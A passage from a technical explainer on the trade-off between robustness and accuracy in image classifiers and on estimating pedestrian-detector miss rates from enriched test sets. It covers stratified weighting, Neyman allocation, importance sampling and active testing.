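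2. The classifier may make errors on only 1% of all inputs. Even if all its errors occur in these contradictions, it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of them.
3. In the 95% of inputs where the reliable feature is correct, the attacker reverses the weak features and creates the same kind of contradiction. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, so it again follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time. This gives 95% × 20% = 19%.

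In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, every feature points to the wrong class. A classifier could get some of these right by sometimes choosing a class that no feature points to, but it would then misclassify some of the far more common unaltered inputs in which every feature points to the right class. When p is at least 50%, this strategy can't raise the limit.

| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
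|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves the results in the last row. The theorem requires p to be at least 50% and below 100%, and the attacker must be able to change each feature by at least 2η. The theorem applies to every classifier, and more data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution.

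However, the theorem applies only to this artificial distribution. To look for a similar pattern in real images, Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the correct label, while adversarial training used only the strongly correlated ones. A pedestrian detector might likewise combine a reliable outline with thousands of slight regularities in texture, but an experiment on two digits cannot show this.

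Comparisons of larger networks also suggest a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet classifiers and fits a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the image change needed to make them misclassify. On that curve, the change needed is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. The networks differ in design as well as accuracy, so the curve doesn't show that higher accuracy caused the vulnerability.

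### When the classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that common image datasets do not resemble the artificial problem. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are about 54 grey levels apart, while attacks in most experiments change each value by at most eight. The classes were also well separated in three other datasets, except for a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

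They then prove that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. This classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. If the separation is 54 grey levels, r is 27. When an attacker changes an image by fewer than 27 levels, the image is still within 27 of its own class and more than 27 from any other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

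The two theorems are compatible because they concern different distributions. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap because they follow bell curves, which have no end. The proof by Yang and colleagues excludes such overlap, but it requires knowing every possible member of each class, not just the examples in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on a finite dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images.

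Some corner cases on the road would break the separation condition. Suppose an image of an empty, unlit road and an otherwise identical image with a pedestrian in dark clothes differ by at most ten grey levels at any pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to eight levels can make the two images identical, so no detector can give the right answer for both. Good separation in a set of clean photographs is therefore weak evidence about how a detector will perform at night.

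Even on well-separated data, trained networks fell short of what the proof allows. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.5% compared with ordinary training, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.8% to 83.5%. On its training images, the adversarially trained network reached 99.8% without an attack and about 93% under attack. The network therefore had enough capacity to classify both unaltered and attacked training images accurately, but much of this accuracy did not carry over to new images.

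This suggests that methods for reducing overfitting should help, and Yang and colleagues tried one of them, dropout. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised one robust network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. The best accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training was still higher, at 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images by 1.7 points but slightly reduced its accuracy under attack.

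### Losses that come from too little data

Adding a correctly labelled example to the training data can make a model worse, even when the network could represent a perfect model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with linear regression, in which a model multiplies each input quantity by a coefficient and adds the results. When several sets of coefficients fit the training data, the paper's method chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

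Suppose the correct coefficients are 1 for the first quantity and 0 for the second. In the original training data, both quantities are always zero, so the model gives both a coefficient of 0, which is correct for the second only by luck. The developers then add one correctly labelled example in which both quantities and the answer are 1. The smallest coefficients that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5, so the first coefficient is now closer to its correct value, but the second is wrong.

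Whether the change helps depends on how much the two quantities vary in use. If their average squares are λ₁ and λ₂ and they vary independently around zero, the average squared error goes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, so the extra example increases the error if λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. More examples that separate the two quantities would remove the problem, so this kind of increase in error can shrink as data accumulate.

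Labels are expensive, but developers may not need many more of them to reduce the ordinary accuracy lost through adversarial training. In *robust self-training*, they train an ordinary model on the labelled data, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then adversarially train a model on both sets. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a toy problem in which this removes most of the loss in accuracy, because an ordinary model can learn to label the extra points from only a few examples. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, a version of the method never increases the ordinary error.

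For neural networks they have measurements instead of a proof. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and allowed attacks of up to eight grey levels:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

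Adding unlabelled images reduced the accuracy loss on unaltered images, relative to ordinary training, from 7.9 points to 3.4. But ordinary training also benefits from unlabelled images, and relative to ordinary self-training, which uses them, the loss was 4.6 points. The extra images therefore removed less than half of the original loss.

Evidence is mixed on whether more labelled data reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy caused by adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data were very scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it with larger datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that doubling a driving dataset will remove the loss.

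Fleet recordings would provide plenty of unlabelled images, but self-training passes the first model's labelling mistakes to the second. If the first detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the second trains on that frame as if the pedestrian were not there. People would need to check a sample of the generated labels for each difficult condition, such as fog.

Training on some kinds of altered images did not reduce accuracy on unaltered ones. Raghunathan and colleagues also rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by about 10% of their width. Training on the worst of ten such changes raised accuracy on unaltered images from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%.

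### Adjusting the balance

Developers can also choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the proportion of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the boundary into another class. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it minimises the average of

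φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ).

The sign of f(x) is the model's answer, and φ is a loss that is small when the product inside it is large and positive. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same after the attack, whether or not they are correct. A smaller λ puts more emphasis on robustness.

Too much emphasis on robustness can produce a useless model. Zhang and colleagues describe a line divided into stripes that alternate between two classes, each so narrow that an attacker can always move a point into the next one. A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly is wrong on every attacked point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it has the lower error under attack. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image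 would also be robust in this sense, because altering the image could not change its output.

Yang and colleagues tested TRADES on trained networks with three settings of a weight, β, where a higher value favours robustness. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under attack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% / 0.0% | 93.5% / 7.9% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% / 43.7% | 92.3% / 79.9% |
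| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% / 46.6% | 90.8% / 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% / 48.6% | 88.9% / 82.1% |

On Restricted ImageNet, whose classes are groups of animals, raising β in TRADES from 3 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy by almost two percentage points and did not improve accuracy under attack. The attacks changed each pixel value by little more than one grey level. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 3 improved both scores. A team that uses TRADES should therefore try several values of β, just as it would try several proportions of natural corner cases.

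It should also compare the settings separately for each class and stratum. According to the survey *A.I. Robustness*, researchers have found that adversarial training can create large differences between groups of data in both accuracy and robustness. A two-point average loss could mean almost no loss on cars and a large loss on wheelchair users.

### Noise that does not transfer

Adversarial training uses the small image changes that most mislead a network, but developers often train on random corruption instead, such as noise or blur. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how much this helps with corruptions the network has not seen. They trained networks to sort images into 16 everyday categories and compared them with people in a laboratory.

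A network trained on one kind of distortion outperformed people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to a person.

Training on many distortions at once did not make networks robust to a noise type left out of training. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions, leaving out one of the two noise types. The networks handled all eight well but scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise type, where chance was about 6% and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

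A later experiment by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had a more encouraging result. It used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on the others and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on unseen shot noise, which imitates the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light, rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, but accuracy on unseen fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Average accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 percentage points.

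The benchmark contains several similar kinds of noise, so a network tested on one had already trained on others like it. It contains fewer corruptions similar to fog. Together, the two experiments show that the number of corruptions in a training set is a poor measure of its coverage. They leave unclear exactly how similar a training corruption must be to a test corruption to help, because the distortions used by Geirhos and colleagues also differed in strength and construction.

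### Why noise training can hurt in fog

Yin and colleagues also found corruptions on which noise training made networks worse. They compared ordinary training with training on random Gaussian noise, adversarial training and AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. They removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because both appear in the test. The percentages for corrupted images are averages over the five levels of severity:

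| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 | 89.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy across all corruptions by 5.6 percentage points, but it almost tripled the error rate in fog, from 10.0% to 28.1%. A team that looked only at the average would choose this network over the one trained normally. On ImageNet, the same method raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

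Yin and colleagues explain the conflict by dividing an image into *spatial frequencies*. High frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as grain and fine texture, while low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture. Noise is much more concentrated in the high frequencies than most natural images are. A network trained on noisy images therefore relies less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast alter.

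They tested this explanation by filtering fine detail out of every image before it reached a network. Accuracy rose on images with noise or blur but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% in low contrast. On images with noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the network with ordinary training made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones.

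The explanation works less well in the other direction. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 81.2% in moderate fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest fog. Matching one statistical property of fog did not prepare the network for it, so developers should be wary of any simple substitute for a real condition until they have tested it on real images.

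AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off, improving accuracy on clean images and on 14 of the 15 corruptions, all except pixelation. A plausible reason is that it alters images in varied ways, so no single kind of alteration dominates what the network learns. But Yin and colleagues also found that AutoAugment made the network more vulnerable at some individual frequencies.

### Preparing for weather, glare and occlusion

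A change of eight grey levels per pixel cannot reproduce sun glare that turns part of an image white, or a parked van that hides half a pedestrian. In their survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note that adversarial images can make a system's decisions more robust even if the images don't resemble anything it will meet in use. They also describe more realistic alterations, such as changing the lighting and contrast or erasing random patches to imitate occlusion.

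Adversarial training is therefore a poor first choice when weather is the main concern. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in fog and by nine on clean images. It is easier to justify when deliberate attacks are a realistic threat, but the benefit must still be large enough to offset the lost accuracy. At the accuracies Raghunathan and colleagues measured for self-training, the robust network would make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 7% of all images. A lower share could justify adversarial training if attackers struck when an error would do the most harm. Physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign, would need separate tests because they can change a small area by far more than eight grey levels.

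These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and tested classifiers, many of them on tiny photographs, so their percentages do not predict how much performance a current detector would lose. A detector can also fail in more ways than a classifier, because an attack can hide a pedestrian or create one that isn't there. Training against the first kind of attack does not necessarily protect against the second. The fog tests by Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann suggest that the need for fog training can also vary between networks that do the same job.

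A team can compare the options by training the same detector in four ways: with ordinary images, with varied mild alterations, with simulated fog, glare and occlusion, and with adversarial images. Each version should receive the same number of updates, because Geirhos and colleagues suspected that some of the gains from their mixed training came from doubling its length. The team should measure misses and false alarms separately in clear weather and in real fog, glare and occlusion. It should also leave at least one expected condition, such as snow, out of all the training sets to find out whether any gains carry over to conditions absent from training.

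## Estimating field performance from a test set enriched with rare cases

A team needs many foggy test encounters to compare pedestrian detectors in real fog, but the raw score on a test set enriched with them does not estimate the miss rate in use. The same test set can serve both purposes if the team has a representative sample of each type of encounter, such as foggy or clear, and knows how often each type occurs in use.

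### The weighted estimate

Detector A from the first section misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary encounters and 30% in corner cases, which make up 1% of encounters in the field. If a team tests it on 10,000 encounters drawn at random from the area of use, about 100 will be corner cases. The detector will miss about 99 pedestrians in the ordinary encounters and 30 in the corner cases. The overall miss rate of 1.29% estimates the field rate without correction.

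With 5,000 ordinary encounters and 5,000 corner cases instead, the raw miss rate is 15.5%. To estimate the rate in use, the team multiplies each stratum's miss rate by its field share and adds the results:

estimated field miss rate = Σ W_h × k_h / n_h

Here W_h is the field share of stratum h, n_h is the number of encounters tested in it, and k_h is the number missed. The result is again 1.29%. Each ordinary encounter counts 1.98 times (99% of field use divided by 50% of the test set) and each corner case 0.02 times. Raw scores on a half-and-half test set reverse the field ranking of detectors A and B, and the weights correct this.

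Sampling a stratum fairly means giving every encounter in it the same chance of selection. Suppose 10% of corner cases in use involve fog, and the detector misses 60% of pedestrians in those cases and about 27% in the rest, for an average of 30%. If fog makes up half of the corner cases in the test set because the team collected them during a foggy week, the measured miss rate on corner cases is 43% and the estimated field rate rises to 1.42%. The team can correct this by making fog a separate stratum. No such correction is possible when cases were chosen because a detector failed on them, since nobody knows what chance each case had of selection.

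The same method works for false alarms, but the weights should be shares of distance or driving time, because a false alarm can occur on any stretch of road. Night might account for 10% of encounters with pedestrians but 25% of the kilometres driven.

### Precision and the size of each stratum

A test encounter is either a miss or not. If the miss rate is m, the variance of a single result is m(1 − m), and the variance of the average over n independent encounters is m(1 − m)/n. Multiplying a stratum's miss rate by W multiplies its variance by W². Because the team samples the strata separately, the variances add up, and the standard error of the weighted estimate is

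standard error = √( Σ W_h² × m_h(1 − m_h) / n_h ).

For detector A and 10,000 encounters, the corner cases in the set affect the standard errors as follows, in percentage points:

| Corner cases in the test set | Corner-case miss rate | Ordinary miss rate | Field miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (random sample) | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 445 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
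| 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 9,000 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. With the random sample, the interval for the detector's miss rate on pedestrians in corner cases is 21% to 39%. With 5,000 corner cases, it is 28.7% to 31.3%, about one-seventh as wide. The estimate of the field miss rate, however, becomes slightly less precise, about as precise as one from a random sample of 6,500 encounters.

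The table also shows that a half-and-half split is rarely necessary. With 2,000 corner cases, the overall estimate is as precise as with a random sample, and the corner-case estimate is more than four times as precise. Increasing the number of corner cases from 5,000 to 9,000 improves the corner-case estimate only slightly and more than doubles the error in the estimated field rate.

The best number for the overall estimate follows from the formula. One more encounter in stratum h reduces the variance by about W_h² m_h(1 − m_h)/n_h². As long as this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the team should move encounters to the first. The reductions become equal when

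n_h is proportional to W_h × √( m_h(1 − m_h) ).

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. For detector A, it gives the 445 corner cases in the table, but it needs only about 17% fewer encounters than a random sample for the same precision. The saving is small because 99 of every 129 misses in use occur in ordinary encounters, among thousands of successes.

### What a test without failures can show

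When a detector misses nothing, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong for a small test. The team can instead ask how high the miss rate could be without making the result surprising. With a true miss rate of m, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. After 300 encounters without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If it has held back only 20 corner cases for verification, as in the first section's example, a perfect result shows only that the miss rate is below about 14%. Detector B, which misses 10% of pedestrians in corner cases, would detect all 20 about one time in eight.

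The same bound explains why proposals for road testing call for such long distances. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends testing for three to ten times the distance at which one mishap would be expected. For a rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, that means 300 million to one billion miles. The shorter distance is enough to support the claimed rate with 95% confidence if no mishap occurs, and the longer distance allows up to four mishaps.

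German traffic has one fatal accident per 226 million kilometres, according to 2016 statistics in *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), a presentation at a European workshop. Showing that an automated car is no worse would therefore take about 680 million kilometres of driving without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would need 93 years to cover that distance, and a software update during that time could invalidate the earlier results.

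### Why video frames are not separate trials

A camera that records ten frames per second produces 100 frames of a pedestrian who is in view for ten seconds. Fifty such encounters yield 5,000 frames. But the frames of one encounter show the same person, coat, light and background, so a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

If ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same encounter, and each encounter has k frames, then n frames are worth about

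n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With k = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 5,000 frames are worth about 99. The standard error of a 30% miss rate is then 4.6 percentage points, the same as with the 100 corner cases of the random sample, though a naive calculation would give 0.65. The bound after a perfect result can be even more misleading. Treating 5,000 frames as independent gives a maximum miss rate of 0.06%, whereas 50 independent encounters support only a claim of about 6%.

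Single frames are often the wrong unit for measuring safety as well. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that a series of misclassified frames can be dangerous even though one alone may matter little. A team could therefore define a miss as failing to report the pedestrian by the time the car has to brake, which gives one result per encounter.

Separate encounters can also be related, since those recorded on one wet evening share the weather, the route and perhaps a dirty lens. To allow for this, the team can draw whole drives at random with replacement from the test set, recompute the estimate, repeat this many times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. With only three foggy drives in the set, this standard error is itself unreliable, and the team needs to add more drives before adding more frames.

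### Uncertain field shares

Adding test encounters does not reduce the error caused by incorrect weights. If corner cases actually make up 2% of encounters, the field miss rate of detector A is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%. A team that assumes a share of 1% will report 1.29%. Each percentage point of error in the share changes the result by 0.29 points, because the two miss rates differ by 29 points.

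Estimating the shares takes much less work than testing the detector, because people only have to assign each encounter to a stratum, not draw boxes. If they sort 10,000 random encounters and find that 1% are corner cases, the standard error of that share is 0.1 percentage points. This contributes about 0.03 points of error to the field miss rate, which is small compared with the 0.14 from a half-and-half test set. With 1,000 sorted encounters, the contribution is 0.09 points, and the total standard error rises to about 0.17.

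These calculations assume that the sorted encounters come from the conditions in which customers will drive. A test fleet's routes and working hours may differ from those, so the team should report a range of results. If it believes that corner cases make up between 0.5% and 2% of encounters, detector A's field miss rate is between 1.15% and 1.58%, not counting sampling error. The team can also record the miss rate for each stratum, so that it can recompute the total without testing again when it has better estimates of the shares.

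As in the search for corner cases, the team should not rely on the detector's output to find encounters, because the people it missed would be left out of both the shares and the miss rates. Staff can compile a more complete list by watching randomly selected stretches of video.

### Strata without samples and heavy tails

Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum that has no test encounters. If wheelchair users in fog make up 0.05% of encounters and the test set has none, their miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. This adds 0.05 percentage points of uncertainty to the field miss rate, which is small compared with the other errors. But the team still doesn't know how often the detector misses this group, and must find, stage or simulate some encounters to learn this.

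Most situations of this kind never get a stratum, because nobody has thought of them. Koopman's talk compares two imaginary worlds. In both, an automated vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test for a billion miles and fix every problem they find:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
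| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after all fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

The second world has a *heavy tail*, a very large number of situations that are each extremely rare but together account for much of the risk. Koopman adds a question mark to the claim that real traffic is like this, and the numbers are illustrative. His essay on robotaxis, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), argues that companies have found too many such cases to catch them all. He compares the problem to estimating lottery payouts from a million tickets, which will probably include no grand prize.

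A team can still estimate the current failure rate when the tail is heavy. In both worlds, about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles establish the rate to within about 6% with 95% confidence. But a heavy tail makes it hard to predict the rate after the fixes, and to build an enriched set that represents all the surprises. A team can look for signs of a heavy tail by counting how many kinds of failure it has seen exactly once. Dividing that number by the total number of failures estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The result would be close to zero in the first world and about 99% in the second. It depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds, so the team should settle the categories before counting.

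Rare combinations of familiar things also belong to the tail. Koopman's essay describes two scenes with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. In one, the person rests a hand on a fixed pole, and in the other, a construction worker holds the pole and will soon turn the sign to "slow". The car should behave differently in each, but a stratum called "stop signs with people nearby" would include both. If the test set contained only the first scene, a low miss rate could hide failures in the second.

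For this reason, the strata should always include a catch-all stratum, which the team should fill with a random sample of the encounters that fit no other stratum. The sample will miss most individual surprises, but it measures their combined effect in proportion to how often they occur.

Liu and Feng argue that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events combined with the number of variables that describe a traffic scene, rather than the tail's shape. They call this combination the "curse of rarity". In perception data, ordinary examples can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while they put the limit of existing rebalancing methods at around a thousand to one. Rarity alone determines how much random testing a team needs. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 million independent trials,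 whether the failures are all alike or all different. But the tail's shape still matters for deciding what to do after the test, because surprises are equally rare in Koopman's two worlds and fixing the failures found helps in only one of them.

### Importance sampling in driving tests

Stratified testing uses one weight for each stratum. *Importance sampling* extends the idea to a separate weight for every test. If P(x) is the probability of test x in natural driving and q(x) the probability with which the testers select it, the failure rate in natural driving is approximately

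(1/n) × Σ failure(x_i) × P(x_i) / q(x_i),

where failure(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weights of 1.98 and 0.02 in the half-and-half set are the same ratio. On average the estimate is correct provided that q(x) is above zero for every situation that can occur in natural driving and produce a failure.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this to crashes. They built simulated traffic from recordings of natural driving, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other vehicles drove naturally. On a two-lane highway, the automated car crashed in about one in six million tests with natural traffic and one in 310 with adversarial traffic. Weighting each crash by P/q brought the second rate into agreement with the first.

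They counted the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, using a confidence level of 90%:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
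| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Crashes on the two-lane highway became 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold. If every crash had the same weight, about 30 crashes would be enough for this precision, and adversarial traffic produces that many in about 9,400 tests. The method needed almost ten times as many tests, probably because a few crashes with large weights dominate the estimate.

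A poor choice of q can make the estimate wrong as well as slow the work down. In one variant of the training method, the adversarial traffic caused more and more crashes, yet the weighted result underestimated the crash rate because the test concentrated on some kinds of crash and seldom sampled others. A growing number of failures is therefore not evidence that an enriched test has become more accurate.

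The weights can vary widely in long scenarios, because the weight of a test is the product of the ratios P/q at every step. If each ratio differs from 1 by 10%, the weight after 100 steps can be anywhere from 0.00003 to 14,000. Liu and Feng report that this can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenarios. Feng and colleagues limit the problem by changing the behaviour of selected vehicles only at critical moments, which leaves most of the ratios at 1.

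Their estimate is unbiased relative to the simulated natural traffic, so an error in that simulation carries over to the result. The experiments varied only road geometry and the movement of other vehicles, not weather or light, so they cannot show how many tests a pedestrian detector would need in fog or low sun. To use the method in those conditions, a team would need a realistic simulation of the sensor and the probability of each condition in use.

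In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose only 118 test cases from about 56,000 recordings of American drivers, which included 90 crashes. They chose the cases to cover unusual situations, then weighted each one so that the set as a whole resembled the recordings. Of the 118 cases, 77 were more unusual than 99% of the recordings.

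With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on which ones a system fails. In the paper's demonstration, a system that failed five cases could have an estimated crash rate from 0.0001 to almost 14 times that of human drivers, depending on the weights of those cases. Applying the method to the human drivers themselves, for whom the correct ratio is 1, gave an estimate of 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. A test set of this size could show that a system is many times more dangerous than human drivers, but not that it is 20% safer. The paper scores a success as 1, but its formula gives a crash rate only if 1 means a crash, so anyone who reuses the formula should check this first.

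### Choosing which encounters to label

A fleet may already have a million recorded encounters, with labels for only 10,000 affordable. *Active testing* selects the encounters whose labels will make the estimate most precise. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, choose them one at a time at random, giving more chance to those on which they expect a large error. They then weight each result to cancel the bias. For the mth of M labels from a pool of N, the weight is

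v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1 ),

where q_m is the probability with which the method selected that item from those still unlabelled. If every remaining item has the same chance, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An item with twice that chance has a weight of about a half when the pool is much larger than the number of labels.

Ideally, each item would be selected with probability proportional to its true loss, and a single label would then give the exact average loss. The true losses aren't known in advance, so active testing estimates them with a second model, called a *surrogate*. On two simpler sets of small images, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half as many.

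Selecting test images by the detector's own uncertainty is risky. For one network trained on just 250 images, this gave a less precise estimate than random selection. Such a network can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and the method then rarely selects its worst mistakes. Kossen and colleagues got better results when the surrogate was a different type of model or a group of separately trained networks.

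A pedestrian detector's confident mistakes are the people it misses entirely. Suppose one such encounter has a hundredth of the usual chance of being selected for labeling. If the team selects it, it receives a weight of about 100, and among 10,000 labels this single miss adds a percentage point to a field miss rate of about 1.3%. If the team does not select it, the estimate is probably too low. Kossen and colleagues limit this problem by setting a minimum chance of selection. A minimum of one tenth of the usual chance caps the weight at about ten.

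Selecting test data also differs from selecting training data. Karamcheti and colleagues found that training on examples no model can learn wastes labels. In a test, such examples count like any others, because the car may still hit a pedestrian who appears as only three lidar points.

A surrogate can also define the strata. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by how well they expected the model to perform on them, and reported efficiency gains of up to ten times over random sampling on computer vision datasets. For detector A, suppose the surrogate identifies 5% of encounters in which the detector misses 24% of pedestrians, compared with 0.095% in the rest. The field miss rate is still 1.29%, but with Neyman allocation the team needs about a fifth as many labels as with a random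 sample. Dividing encounters into ordinary and corner cases saved only 17% of labels, because that division predicts the detector's misses less well.

Newer work on language models reports smaller reductions in labeling. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random selection, and the largest gains came when few examples were labeled. If that error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, random selection would need at most about 39% more labels to match it. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed for selection and adds a running estimate of how accurate the result is, which could help a team notice that its surrogate is failing. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes a method that a team can apply within each stratum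 after fixing the strata. None of the three papers establishes how many fewer labels a perception team would need for driving data.

### Allocating a fixed labelling budget

A team that can afford to label 10,000 encounters could proceed as follows:

1. Define the strata and what counts as a miss before looking at the detector's results. Every encounter should belong to exactly one stratum, with one stratum for everything else.
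2. Sort a large random sample of encounters from the intended area of use into the strata, and record the field shares with a plausible range for each.
3. Label a pilot sample of perhaps 200 encounters per stratum for a first estimate of the miss rates. Where the pilot finds no misses, assume a rate of 3/200, or 1.5%, for planning.
4. Set a minimum size for each stratum that needs its own result. For a standard error of s, the size is m(1 − m)/s². A miss rate of about 30% with a standard error of one percentage point requires 2,100 encounters.
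5. Distribute the remaining labels by Neyman allocation, counting those already assigned. For detector A, almost all of them go to ordinary encounters.
6. Select encounters at random within each stratum, from as many different drives as possible. If the team uses active testing, it should set a minimum chance of selection and record the chance of every encounter it labels.
7. Report the miss rate of each stratum, then the weighted field miss rate for the likely shares and for both ends of their range. Calculate the standard errors by resampling whole drives.

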